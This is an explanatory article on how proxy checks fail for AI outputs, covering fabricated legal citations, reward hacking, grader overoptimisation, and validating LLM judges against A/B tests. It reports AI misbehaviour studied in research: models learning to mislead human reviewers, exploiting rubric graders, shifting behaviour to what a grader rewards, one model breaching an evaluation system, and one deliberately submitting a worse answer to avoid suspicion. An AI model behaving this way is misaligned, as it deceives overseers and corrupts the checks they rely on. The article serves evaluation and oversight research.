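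In *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 case in New York, a lawyer used ChatGPT to research a filing and included cases that did not exist. A colleague signed the filing without looking up any of the cases, and later told the judge that he had read it mainly for flow and grammar. The lawyer who did the research had asked ChatGPT whether one of the cases was real, and the answer was yes. The judge fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000.

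Some judges responded by asking for an additional certificate. In 2023, Brantley Starr, a federal judge in Texas, began requiring lawyers to certify either that they had not used generative AI or that a person would check anything it drafted against traditional legal sources. A lawyer can sign such a certificate as carelessly as the filing itself, but the certificate specifies what the person has to check and which sources to check it against.

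The High Court in London went further in June 2025, in *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey*. It held that lawyers who use AI for research have a professional duty to check it against authoritative sources, and that the heads of law firms and barristers' chambers must take practical steps to make sure they do. In another case it heard alongside *Ayinde*, a solicitor had relied on his client's legal research, and 18 of the 45 authorities cited did not exist.

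These rules require lawyers to check a filing before signing it, and penalize those who don't. They do not require the lawyer's conclusion to be right, which would be hard to demand in a legal system where two sides argue opposite conclusions. In practice, most penalties involve invented authorities, which a judge can detect in minutes. A lawyer who cites real cases but overstates what they decided is much less likely to be penalized.

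Courts can tolerate this weakness better than a hospital can. In court, opposing lawyers have a strong reason to attack a bad argument, and a judge examines the legal question before deciding it, whereas nobody at the hospital has the job of arguing for pump B.

### Comprehension audits

AI developers face a version of the same problem inside their own companies, where AI systems now write most of the code. Anthropic reported that Claude led 26% of its research and development work in August 2026, meaning that the model did most of a task from a high-level request while a person supervised and approved the result. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, point out that a person can supervise and approve work without understanding it. They propose that independent auditors test whether the people responsible understand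 the work.

An audit would resemble the oral examination of a thesis. The auditors would choose a piece of work, such as a completed experiment or a change to how a model is trained, and study the code, results and records before notifying anyone. They would then call in the people responsible at short notice and question them for perhaps ninety minutes. Those people would be allowed to use AI tools to find and display their work, but not to produce answers.

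At least one of them must be able to explain each important part of the design, the code and the process thoroughly, and must show that the team examined its results with due care. Nobody has to explain why a neural network behaves as it does, since the whole field lacks that knowledge. The auditors then award one of three grades:

- a pass, if the team understands every aspect examined;
- a conditional pass, if it has a gap in a less important area, which it must close by a deadline;
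- a failure, if it lacks understanding of something important.

After a failure, the company may not release anything that depends on the work until the team fixes the problem. After repeated failures, a whole unit can lose its permission to release. Teams can appeal, and the company may not punish individuals for what an audit reveals. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 study by Mosier and others in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and showed less automation bias, so they expect the prospect of an audit to improve understanding too.

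Auditors would examine only a sample. If a share f of all work would fail, the chance that n randomly chosen audits include at least one failure is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If a quarter of the work is failing, 17 audits give a 99% chance of finding at least one failure, but if 5% is failing, it takes 90 audits to reach the same chance. This assumes that auditors recognise every failure they meet. If articulate teams convinced auditors that half of the failing work was sound, the first case would need 35 audits instead of 17.

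To show that human review is already declining, Bodkin and colleagues analysed contributions to the public code of 224 organisations that work on AI. They compared the first quarter of 2024, before coding agents were common, with the period from late 2025 to June 2026.

| | Early 2024 | By mid-2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Contributions without detected AI use that another person reviewed | about 80% | about 80% |
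| Contributions from accounts that submit in bulk that another person reviewed | about 50% | below 30% |
| Comments per 1,000 lines, no AI use detected | 100 (index) | 46 |
| Comments per 1,000 lines, AI use detected | 100 (index) | 36 |

Contributions with detected AI use typically had a review rate about eight percentage points lower than the others, but this gap disappeared when the researchers weighted each contributor equally. So reviewers still formally sign off on contributions from ordinary accounts, but they now leave far fewer comments that suggest someone read the code. A manager who tracked only the share of contributions with a review would see little change.

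Reviewers may be working as hard as ever on far more code, which could explain the fall in comments per line. The median regular contributor submitted 183% more code, or nearly three times as much. If reviewers had written as many comments as before, the rate per line would have dropped to about 35% of its old level, close to what the study found for AI-assisted work. Each line would still get less attention, although some of the new code may be routine and need less. Public projects may also differ from the private work of the leading labs.

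Bodkin and colleagues note that an audit could go wrong if auditors lack expertise or depend for income on the company they examine, or if teams study the code the night before. The short notice and the auditors' freedom to ask unplanned questions are meant to make this cramming harder.

A deeper objection is that understanding is also a proxy, because the target claim is that the work is sound, and people can understand unsound work. The cardiologists who prescribed encainide and flecainide would have passed an oral examination on their reasoning, even though the drugs were killing some of their patients.

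Understanding is still a better proxy than a signature, because reviewers have to engage with some of the substance of the work to acquire it. If an auditor asked the purchasing officer which of the forty sources compares pump A with pump B, she would be unable to answer, which would expose the flaw that all three of her checks missed. A team that understands its code is also better able to notice when something breaks. But no AI lab has tried comprehension audits yet, so nobody knows whether work that passes contains fewer serious mistakes than work that fails.

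## How training and selection change what a passed check means

A hospital could find out how often reports that pass its check are correct by putting last year's reports through gold-standard review. That rate would hold for reports produced in the same way. If the supplier then has its system redo each report until it passes, or trains the system to pass, the hospital will receive different reports, and more of the passing ones may be wrong.

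Drugs pose a milder form of this problem because a molecule does not adapt to the assay, the laboratory test that measures its effect. Torcetrapib would have raised HDL just as much if nobody had measured it. But a company that screens thousands of compounds and develops the one with the best assay result will favour compounds that change the marker by any mechanism, including harmful ones, and compounds that scored well by chance. AI developers select outputs in a similar way, and they also train their systems, repeatedly adjusting them to produce more of whatever scored well. Some AI systems can also reason about how they will be graded and act accordingly.

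### Retrying until the check passes

Selection alone can make a pass much less informative. Suppose a system has 100 tasks, half easy and half hard. It gets 90% of its attempts right on the easy tasks and 10% on the hard ones. The proxy check passes 95% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones. The table shows the average results if the system may retry each task until an answer passes.

| Attempts allowed per task | Tasks that pass | Right answers | Wrong answers | Share of passes that are right |
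| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 62.5 | 47.5 | 15.0 | 76% |
| 2 | 79.2 | 55.4 | 23.7 | 70% |
| 3 | 87.1 | 57.9 | 29.2 | 66% |
| 5 | 94.8 | 60.0 | 34.9 | 63% |
| No limit | 100 | 61.3 | 38.7 | 61% |

The check still passes 95% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones. But about 32 of the 37.5 tasks whose first answer fails the check are hard, and most answers that pass on hard tasks are wrong.

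Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives a formula for this. Let s be the chance that a single attempt passes, and a the chance that it is right and also passes. With up to N attempts at a task,

chance of submitting a right answer = (a ÷ s) × [1 − (1 − s)ᴺ]

As N grows, the part in square brackets approaches 1, so the chance of a right answer approaches a ÷ s and never exceeds it. For the hard tasks, a is 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.095 and s is 0.095 + 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.365, which gives a ceiling of 26%.

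Retrying produces more right answers, so whether it is worthwhile depends on how much harm the wrong ones do. If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, one attempt per task has a net value of 32.5 right answers, and unlimited retries reduce that to 22.6.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found the same pattern in real programs. They let models retry short programming problems until a program passed the standard tests, then ran a more thorough set of hidden tests. Even if attempts were free, the best limit on the number of attempts was often below ten, and for a weak model it could be zero if bugs did enough harm. Some weaker models could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o however often they retried. Much of the effect came from programming problems whose standard tests were poor.

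Switching to a better model can also change how often wrong answers pass. On three sets of programming problems, Iyengar found that wrong programs from more capable models passed more often. The hospital therefore could not assume that a false-pass rate measured on one version of the system applied to the next, even if the new version made fewer mistakes.

Adding judges may not help. On a set of maths problems, a third of the wrong answers persuaded at least six of eight LLM judges. Iyengar proves that, with enough retries, a majority vote makes passing answers less reliable if it raises the acceptance rate of wrong answers by a larger factor than that of right ones. Real judges met this condition on the maths problems but not on difficult science questions.

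### Goodhart's law

In a 1975 discussion of monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart wrote that an observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it". The better-known version is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) credits Keith Hoskin with the rewording and Marilyn Strathern with making it popular.

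Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguished four ways in which this can happen.

| Variant | What goes wrong | In the pump reports |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Regressional | The proxy measures quality with some noise, so the highest scores are partly luck | The best-scoring report is less good than its score suggests |
| Extremal | Optimisation reaches cases where the old relation no longer holds | Forty sources suggest a thorough search, but four hundred suggest padding |
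| Causal | Changing the proxy does not change the quality that used to go with it | Repairing links does not make a careless supplier careful |
| Adversarial | The system or its supplier manipulates the check | The supplier learns which sources the officer opens and gets only those right |

The regressional variant has a simple formula when quality and noise both follow a normal curve and the noise averages zero:

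expected quality = average + (score − average) × variance of quality ÷ (variance of quality + variance of noise)

If the two variances are equal, a report that scores 20 points above average is probably only about 10 points better than average. Choosing the highest score is still sensible, and the officer can correct for the exaggeration. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes this as the easiest variant to deal with, and the extremal variant as harder to anticipate because the relation between proxy and goal can change sharply.

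Noise can do more damage when it does not follow a normal curve. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that the outcome depends on how often the gap between measure and goal is extremely large. If huge gaps are common enough, the highest scores come mostly from errors in the measure. Raising the score further may then do nothing for the goal, which they call the weak form of Goodhart's law, or harm it, which they call the strong form.

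### Paying for what can be measured

Economists have studied a similar problem in employment contracts. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, model an employee who divides their attention among several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure well. The burden of the work depends on the employee's total effort, so a bonus for one task draws attention away from the others. Their leading example is paying teachers according to pupils' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would neglect curiosity and creative thinking to concentrate on the basic skills in the test, and one teacher in South Carolina gave her pupils the answers.

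In the model, a fixed wage can be better than a bonus even when the employer can measure some of the work well. In general, the harder it is to measure one task, the weaker the incentives should be for the tasks that compete with it. An employer can also give one person the easily measured tasks, with strong incentives, and another person the rest.

Leaving a check out of the reward is the AI training equivalent of a fixed wage. The supplier could also use one tool to format reports and repair links and another to assess the evidence, and train only the first on the officer's checks. The comparison with employees is limited because a teacher on a fixed wage may still care whether pupils learn, whereas an AI system will assess evidence well only if some other part of its training taught it to.

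### When a proxy is safe to optimise

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when improving a proxy can never make the real result worse. They call a proxy "hackable" if one possible way of behaving scores higher than another on the proxy but lower on the true goal.

Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, all equally important to its owner. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because it scores a clean attic above a clean bedroom and kitchen. A proxy that counts the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, as long as the robot either cleans a room or leaves it alone, with nothing in between. Although this proxy ignores the kitchen, switching from one choice of rooms to another never raises the proxy's score while making the result worse for the owner.

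This safety disappears if the robot can also act at random. Suppose it can either clean only the attic, or always clean the kitchen and clean the attic nine times in ten. The proxy scores these plans 1 and 0.9, but the owner values them at 1 and 1.9. More generally, Skalse and colleagues prove that if the robot may use any random mixture of actions, no proxy is safe unless the proxy or the true goal rates all behaviour equally. If the robot is limited to a finite set of behaviours, some safe and useful proxy exists, though finding it may require knowing the true goal.

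Skalse and colleagues set a very strict standard for an unhackable proxy, comparable to requiring that no conceivable drug could improve a marker and harm patients. A proxy fails even if training would never lead the system to the harmful behaviour, and they acknowledge that limited optimisation of a hackable proxy might be safe. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) uses a less strict definition. It starts with a proxy that correlates with the true goal under the system's original behaviour, and defines reward hacking as optimising that proxy until the true result is worse than it was originally.

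### Experiments on optimising against a grader

The theory shows that optimisation can ruin a proxy but not how soon it will. Developers often train language models with a reward model, which predicts which of two answers a person would prefer. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured what happens when a system optimises such a score too hard. Asking people to judge enough answers would have been expensive, so a large reward model replaced them as the gold standard, and smaller reward models trained on its preferences served as proxies.

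The researchers optimised answers against each proxy in two ways: by picking the highest-scoring of n answers, and by reinforcement learning, which trains the model to produce high-scoring answers. The proxy score kept rising, but the gold score rose and then fell. They fitted these curves:

gold score when picking the best of n = d × (α − βd)

gold score with reinforcement learning = d × (α − β log d)

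Here d measures how far the answers have moved from what the original model would write, and α and β depend on the proxy. With best-of-n selection, the gold score peaks at d = α ÷ 2β, and the gain falls to zero at twice that distance. The distance grows slowly with n, from about 1.4 for 20 answers to 2.4 for 1,000 and 3.2 for 60,000. Larger proxies and more training data made the decline less severe.

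Because the gold standard was a model, the experiment could not show what happens when people's judgements are wrong. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) used a similar setup with newer models in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. They derived a law that also accounts for how much preference data the proxy learned from, and it fitted their results closely.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained one model to answer questions about long stories and another to write programs, using automatic rewards meant to imitate human approval. Human reviewers had three minutes to judge an answer or ten minutes to judge a program. They approved more of the models' work after this training than before it, although the work was hardly more often right. The table gives the share of wrong work they accepted.

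| Task and source of reward | Before training | After training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Story questions, grader built for the task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Story questions, general-purpose grader | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

However, the training setup had serious faults. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts), Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll examined the code and found that the graders never saw the stories. The model saw only a short extract, which in about 87% of cases did not contain enough information to answer the question. The graders could therefore reward only arguments that sounded right, and the model could not learn to answer correctly.

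Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general-purpose grader, a newer model and the full stories, and accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. They did not repeat the human study or retrain the programming model, which had also received shortened problems. Wen's results are therefore weak evidence about ordinary training, but they show what can happen when a grader judges an argument without its evidence. The purchasing officer does much the same when she approves a report without reading its sources.

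More recent experiments use a rubric, a list of criteria that an LLM judge checks each answer against. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a small model to answer medical and science questions. GPT-4o-mini graded the answers in some runs, and the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B graded them in others. Three leading models not used in training judged the same answers against the same rubrics.

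With GPT-4o-mini as grader, the training score rose sharply while the panel's score levelled off. As training went on, the three panel members unanimously rejected a growing share of the criteria that GPT-4o-mini had newly marked as met since the previous measurement. This share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With GPT-OSS-120B as grader, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend.

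Testing GPT-4o-mini as a grader before training would have given little warning. It wrongly credited only about 10% of all criteria on the untrained model's medical answers. This figure is not directly comparable with the share of new credits that were wrong, but it shows that a grader can look fairly accurate until a system starts learning from its grades.

The graders' mistakes were fairly ordinary. They accepted answers that met only part of a criterion, treated implied points as if they had been stated, or gave credit just for discussing the right topic. For example, a grader might tick "compares the two pumps on low blood sugar" because the report has a paragraph about low blood sugar. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists other ways to get a better score from a grader, including flattery, self-praise and long answers.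 It introduces a testbed in which researchers plant a known bias in the grader and observe when the model begins to exploit it during training.

A stronger grader did not solve the whole problem. Judges using the rubric preferred the model trained with the stronger grader, but judges without a rubric preferred the original model. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, concise and relevant. The rubrics mostly rewarded answers for what they included, so a model could raise its score by adding more claims.

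### Systems that take the grader into account

A system can exploit a grader without representing it at all, because training reinforces whatever scores well. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) looked for the narrower case in which a model changes its behaviour according to what it believes the grader rewards. This is hard to detect in normal tests, because when the grader rewards the intended behaviour, a model that seeks the grader's reward behaves the same as one that does what its developers intend.

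The researchers therefore made two copies of a model and trained them on invented documents with opposite messages. In one test, one copy's documents said that the grader rewards finishing a task while OpenAI's leadership values honesty, and the other copy's documents said the reverse. Both copies then faced a task that they could complete only by breaking an explicit promise. The researchers used versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. The table gives the share of cases in which the model broke its promise.

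| | Told that the grader rewards finishing | Told that the grader rewards honesty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Early version | 40% | 24% |
| Late version | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78. On average across 14 coding tests, later versions also followed the grader's supposed preferences more often, while their choices between other authorities changed comparatively little. The trend varied between tests, and the released o3 had further training. In a separate experiment, a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that had learned to cheat for reward was more than twice as sensitive to the grader's preferences as the ordinary version (86 points versus 33).

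If a model behaves this way, whether it passes a check depends partly on whether it predicts that a grader will reward the right behaviour. It might keep its promises in a test that rewards honesty, then break them in a hospital where it predicts that only finished reports will count. Drug trials don't have this problem because a drug can't detect that it is being tested.

Some models go to great lengths to pass a test. The UK AI Security Institute describes a hacking test that was impossible to solve because of a configuration error. A model taking the test ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into the institute's evaluation system, which triggered a security alert but did no damage. Højmark and colleagues cite an Anthropic model that obtained the correct answers without permission, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score might look suspicious.

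Overseers can sometimes catch such plans by reading the reasoning a model writes before it acts. But written reasoning is a proxy for what drives the model's behaviour, and AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) finds that such reasoning is becoming a weaker basis for oversight.

### Checks kept out of training

It helps to keep some checks out of training so that the system never learns to pass them. Mahmoud's panel showed that the model had stopped improving while its training score was still rising. With the weak grader, the score on HealthBench, a separate set of medical questions, peaked at step 200 and lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. Stroebl's hidden tests also caught faulty programs that had passed the standard ones.

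A check kept out of training is less useful if it makes the same mistakes as the check used in training. In Wen's programming experiment, the reward came from two simple tests. Reviewers later wrote their own tests, which the model had never seen, and some wrong programs passed all of them. Before training, wrong programs had typically failed the reviewers' first test. The reviewers' tests were mostly simple too, so a program that handled simple inputs could pass both sets. The shortened problems make the size of this effect uncertain, but the rubric experiment showed a similar problem. The panel's judges had not taken part in training, but those who used the training rubric missed the decline that judges without a rubric noticed.

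If the supplier trains its system on the officer's link check, the officer will learn very little from a second link checker, even one the supplier has never seen. The officer would learn more by asking for a direct comparison of the two pumps.

A check also loses some of its independence if developers use it to choose which version to release. Choosing the best of 20 versions optimizes against the check far less than thousands of training steps do, but the winning score will still be partly due to luck. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest also measuring how much the model's answers depend on seeing the rubric, which needs no outside judge. The panel's score usually stopped improving at about the time this dependence stopped shrinking.

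Developers can also vary the check during training. Gao and colleagues estimate what would happen if developers collected fresh human judgements and built a new reward model in each of k rounds. If α and β stayed constant, the final gold score would increase by

β × d × log k

By this formula, going from one round to ten helps as much as going from ten to a hundred. Fresh judgements reduce the decline that comes from optimizing one proxy too far, but do not remove regressional error. Gao and colleagues did not test the estimate, and expected it to fail if the rounds became too short.

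*Rubric Dropout* (2026) proposes varying the rubric, and tests this by comparing the training judge with a stronger judge from another model family on unfamiliar questions. It also tracks the ordinary training score, because a smaller gap between the judges could simply mean the model learned less.

Højmark's experiments suggest a limit to varying the checks. Variation makes it harder to exploit one grader, but a model can still succeed by working out what each new grader rewards. Højmark and colleagues expect longer training across many tasks to encourage this strategy because it works almost everywhere. A wider range of training tasks would not remove it as long as the model guessed correctly, because its answers would look the same as those of a model that did what its developers intended.

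Even if the officer never told the supplier that she checks for direct comparisons, it would gradually learn this from the reports she returned for lacking one. The supplier might then find real comparisons, in which case her check would have improved the reports, or it might add a paragraph that only looked like a comparison. The pass rate would rise either way, so she would need gold-standard review of an audit sample to tell which had happened.

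## Measuring whether a check predicts the outcome

The supplier needs evidence from earlier changes to judge whether a change that raises the pass rate will also improve the recommendations. Schultzberg treats each change as a clinical trial, with an effect on a marker and an effect on an outcome. Many companies can measure both effects because they run A/B tests, which randomly give some users the new version of a product and others the old one.

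Schultzberg's main example is a customer support system. Before each release, the company runs a test, called an eval, in which an LLM judge scores whether sample replies solve the customer's problem and follow company policy. The outcome the company cares about is whether the problem stays solved, meaning that the customer neither needs a human agent nor contacts support again within seven days.

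### Four levels of validity

| Level | Question | Usual evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Single outputs | Does the judge agree with people about individual replies? | People and the judge label the same replies |
| Whole systems | Does the eval rank different models as people do? | Benchmark scores and human preferences |
| Single users | Within one experiment, does the change affect the outcome only through the marker? | Marker and outcome for the same users |
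| Changes | Do changes that raise the score more also improve the outcome more? | Many past changes with both effects measured |

Companies usually collect evidence at the first two levels, but they need evidence at the last level to make a release decision. The third level is Prentice's condition. Companies can rarely test it because the eval scores replies to sample questions, while the outcome concerns live customers.

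Suppose the judge's ratings match people's ratings on every reply. A new version gives more correct replies, but they are so long that customers stop reading and call instead. The new version's higher score accurately reflects the correctness of its replies but is a misleading measure of whether the change helped.

Even Prentice's condition does not prevent this kind of failure. In an example from Schultzberg's proof, every change raises the marker by one or two points, and the outcome depends only on the marker. But a higher marker helps users in half of the changes and harms them in the other half, and the size of the rise can't be used to tell which.

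*When Both Sides Adapt* (2026) points out that people write different prompts for different models, so an eval with fixed prompts may test requests that the new model's users would not make.

*The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (2026) describes a video service that showed members AI-written reasons for its recommendations. Its developers considered high agreement between the LLM judge and people necessary but not sufficient, so they ran a five-week A/B test on tens of millions of members. Sessions in which members found something to play rose by 0.3%. The test compared showing explanations with showing none, so it showed that explanations helped, but not that those with higher scores would help more.

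### From past changes to a decision rule

Schultzberg's method starts with a log of past changes of the same kind, each with a measured effect on the eval score and on the outcome. The support example has an invented log of 200 changes. Their true effects on the score have a variance of 4, their true effects on the outcome have a variance of 0.09, and the R² between the two is 0.6. (All effects are in percentage points.)

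The company sees only estimates of these effects, because an eval uses a limited number of tasks and an A/B test a limited number of users. In the example, this sampling noise adds 1 to the first variance and 0.09 to the second, which makes the relationship look much weaker:

observed R² = 0.6 × [4 ÷ (4 + 1)] × [0.09 ÷ (0.09 + 0.09)] = 0.24

Statisticians can estimate the noise from the size of each test and subtract it from the observed variances to recover the 0.6. This assumes that the errors in the two measurements are uncorrelated, which may not hold when a company calculates both from the same customer sessions. In a simulation with errors correlated at 0.5, the method gave an R² of 0.98.

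The next step is to predict the outcome for a new change. If x is the measured effect on the score,

predicted effect on outcome = 0.05 + 0.093 × (x − 0.5)

where 0.05 and 0.5 are the average effects of past changes. True effects scatter around the prediction with a standard deviation of about 0.22. Suppose the company accepts at most a 10% chance that a change it releases brings no benefit or does harm. The prediction then has to be at least 1.28 standard deviations above zero, or about 0.28 points. Schultzberg applies the same limit to the chance of rejecting a change that would have helped.

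| Measured effect on score | Decision |
| --- | --- |
| 2.94 points or more | Release without an A/B test |
| Between −3.02 and 2.94 | Run an A/B test |
| −3.02 points or less | Reject |

The limit for release is a version of the surrogate threshold effect. On the eval alone, the company would release about 14% of changes and reject 6%. It would have to test the other 80%, so even a fairly good eval replaces only a fifth of the experiments. The limit for release would rise from 2.94 points to 4.84 if R² were 0.3, and fall to 2.36 if the eval's standard error were halved.

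These limits assume that the company knows the true variances and averages. In practice it estimates them from its log, and a short log can give a bad rule. When Schultzberg simulated logs of 100 changes and set the acceptable risk at 5%, a fifth of the logs produced a rule with a higher risk than that. With 400 changes, 6% of the logs did.

Mixing different kinds of change is more dangerous. Suppose rewording the system's instructions usually lowers both the eval score and the outcome, while replacing the model usually raises both. Within each kind, the size of the effect on the score doesn't predict the size of the effect on the outcome. Pooling the two kinds can still give an R² of 0.81, because the change in score indicates whether the model or the instructions changed. That R² would mislead a company choosing between two sets of instructions. The log can also mislead if the company ran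 A/B tests only on changes that had already done well on the eval. In one example, the method gave an R² of 1 when the true value was 0.6.

### Judges that treat two versions differently

A judge that makes mistakes at the same rate on both versions only shrinks the measured effect. If it passes 90% of right outputs (its sensitivity) and rejects 95% of wrong ones (its specificity), it multiplies every effect by 0.90 + 0.95 − 1 = 0.85. A true gain of 2 points then looks like 1.7. Unequal error can do much more harm. In this example from Schultzberg, the judge is 3 points less sensitive to the new version, perhaps because it dislikes the new style:

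| | Old version | New version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Outputs that are right | 63% | 65% |
| Right outputs that pass | 90% | 87% |
| Wrong outputs that pass | 5% | 5% |
| All outputs that pass | 58.55% | 58.30% |

The new version is right 2 points more often but passes 0.25 points less often:

measured effect = 0.85 × 2.0 − 3 × 0.65 = −0.25

Running the eval on more tasks would only make the company more confident in the wrong conclusion.

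*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) found a larger reversal in real data. On a set of biology questions, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but two LLM judges put it 12.7 and 11.5 points behind. Both judges were much worse at telling correct answers from incorrect ones for Gemma than for Qwen. Correcting the results with a single set of error rates for both models put Gemma even further behind, by 33 and 22 points. Using separate error rates for each model still put Gemma behind, by 0.2 and 6.6 points, with margins of error too wide to be useful. Only prediction-powered inference, a correction explained below, put Gemma ahead, though it overstated the lead at about 14 points.

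Agreement with people can hide such a bias. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, had six LLM judges grade 860 student essays on four topics. Their average scores were in "substantial agreement" with human ratings by the usual standard (a kappa of 0.66, where 1 is perfect). Yet the judges' scores differed significantly between topics (p = 0.0002), while the human ratings of the same essays did not (p = 0.47). The judges had mainly been too generous to essays on one topic.

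In Arawjo's simulations with rating scales, false findings were most common when agreement was between about 0.80 and 0.90. A likely reason is that when a judge has little random error, a small consistent bias looks like a clear difference.

### Results from real products

Schultzberg tried the method on public data from Upworthy, a website that tested different headlines for the same article. The analysis used one headline change from each of 183 tests. GPT-4o-mini rated how clearly each headline told readers what they would get, and the outcome was the share of readers who clicked. After the correction for noise, the R² was 0.023. The resulting rule would let a headline skip an A/B test only if its rating rose by 134 points on a 100-point scale, so no headline could qualify.

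Sending every change to an A/B test is the right response when a check has no record of predicting the outcome. But the result is weak evidence against LLM judges in general, because the eval measured clarity and the outcome was clicks. A headline that withholds the point of a story may be less clear and still attract more clicks. The 183 changes also fell into ten kinds, with only 9 to 27 of each, which is too few to tell whether clarity mattered for a particular kind. The rule released no changes, so the data could not show whether the changes it releases help.

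Microsoft made a similar comparison for a tool that suggests edits while programmers type. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) compares five offline benchmarks with the results of 20 A/B tests. No correlation between a benchmark and users' behaviour was statistically significant after adjustment for the number of comparisons, and some correlations changed sign between the project's two phases. On a benchmark of common editing situations, models with higher scores tended to have more suggestions accepted, but the scores were more strongly linked to having more suggestions dismissed, so these models may simply have made more suggestions. Most of the correlations come from eight to ten experiments per phase and include sampling noise, so the true relationships may be stronger than the measured ones.

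At the bank Nubank, eval results tracked customer satisfaction much more closely. In *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale*, Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues (2026) compared about ten versions of a system that helps customers whose bank cards have not arrived. Versions that failed the evals less often had higher customer satisfaction. The two versions whose failure rates fell most, by roughly 20 to 25 points, raised a standard satisfaction score by 37 points.

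However, the evals had already screened out unpromising versions, and the ten that remained built on each other, so they were not independent changes. The starting version could only look up information or transfer the customer to a person, while later ones could track a card and order a replacement. An eval that detects such a large improvement may not distinguish between two similar versions.

In another favourable case, *A/B Agent* (2026), an LLM judge scored proposed product strategies for correctness, and the scores correlated at 0.74 with the strategies' results in A/B tests. Some evals evidently predict outcomes, but a company cannot assume its own does just because another company's did.

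Even an A/B test may measure a surrogate. Readers can click on a headline without learning anything, and a customer who never gets in touch again may have given up rather than been helped.

### Keeping the evidence once a check is in use

When a check works well enough to replace A/B tests, a company loses the evidence those tests gave about the check. Under the rule in the support example, the company measures outcomes only for changes that move the score by between −3.02 and 2.94 points. It releases changes with larger gains on the eval alone, so it never learns how they turned out. If developers start to find changes that raise the judge's score without helping customers, most of the damage will be among those releases. Schultzberg proves that the data the company still collects is compatible with any failure rate among them, from 0% to 100%.

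In a simulation, Schultzberg let the relationship between eval scores and outcomes break down partway through, so that beyond a certain point higher scores went with worse outcomes. The simulated company kept releasing about 19 of every 150 proposed changes based on the eval alone. About 31% of these failed to help, although the rule was meant to keep that share to at most 10%. Statistical monitoring of the remaining A/B tests detected the problem in only 1.7% of runs.

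The remedy is to audit a random share of the changes the company would otherwise release untested, by running an A/B test on each. When the company audited 40% of them, it detected the breakdown in 96% of runs, typically three or four periods after the breakdown began. Auditing a smaller share also works but takes longer. Audits don't have to delay a release, because the company can keep a small share of users on the old version while everyone else gets the new one.

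The sample has to be random, because if the company audited only the changes that looked suspicious, it would learn little about the ones that looked fine, which make up most of its releases. Drug regulators don't have to choose which drugs to check under accelerated approval, because they require a confirmatory trial for every one. The hospital could send a random share of its approved pump reports to a specialist, ideally before the contract becomes binding.

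### How many passes to audit

The formula for comprehension audits also works here, with f as the share of passing reports that are wrong. Setting the chance that n audits find no errors, (1 − f)ⁿ, at 5% gives the largest false share that is still compatible, at 95% confidence, with an audit that finds no errors:

f = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3 ÷ n

If an audit of 300 passes finds no errors, the share of false passes is below about 1%. Microsoft's report on Copilot contains the same calculation for a survey that 25 users answered. None of them thought the new model's suggestions were worse, so if they were typical, the share of all users who thought so is below 11.3%.

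An audit that finds errors has to be larger to support the same conclusion:

| Wrong reports found | Audits needed for a false share below 5% | Audits needed for a false share below 1% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 59 | 299 |
| 1 | 93 | 473 |
| 2 | 124 | 628 |

The hospital should choose the sample size in advance, because extending the audit whenever it finds an error gives a bad check extra chances to pass. The sample size needed hardly depends on how many reports the system writes, so 300 audits are enough for 10,000 reports or a million. A new version of the system needs a new sample.

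Exposing a bad check takes far fewer audits. The purchasing officer's checks passed 180 wrong reports among 964, so 20 random audits would have had a 98% chance of finding at least one.

If reviewers recognise only 60% of wrong reports, an audit of 300 passed reports that finds no errors puts the share of passed reports that are wrong below about 1.7%. Showing that the share is below 1% takes a clean audit of 498. A clean audit also does not show that the check helped. If 999 in every 1,000 reports were right to begin with, an audit of 300 passed reports would probably find no errors even if the check passed everything. To find out whether the check separates right reports from wrong ones, the hospital also has to audit some of the reports that failed the check.

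### Correcting many cheap labels with a few expensive ones

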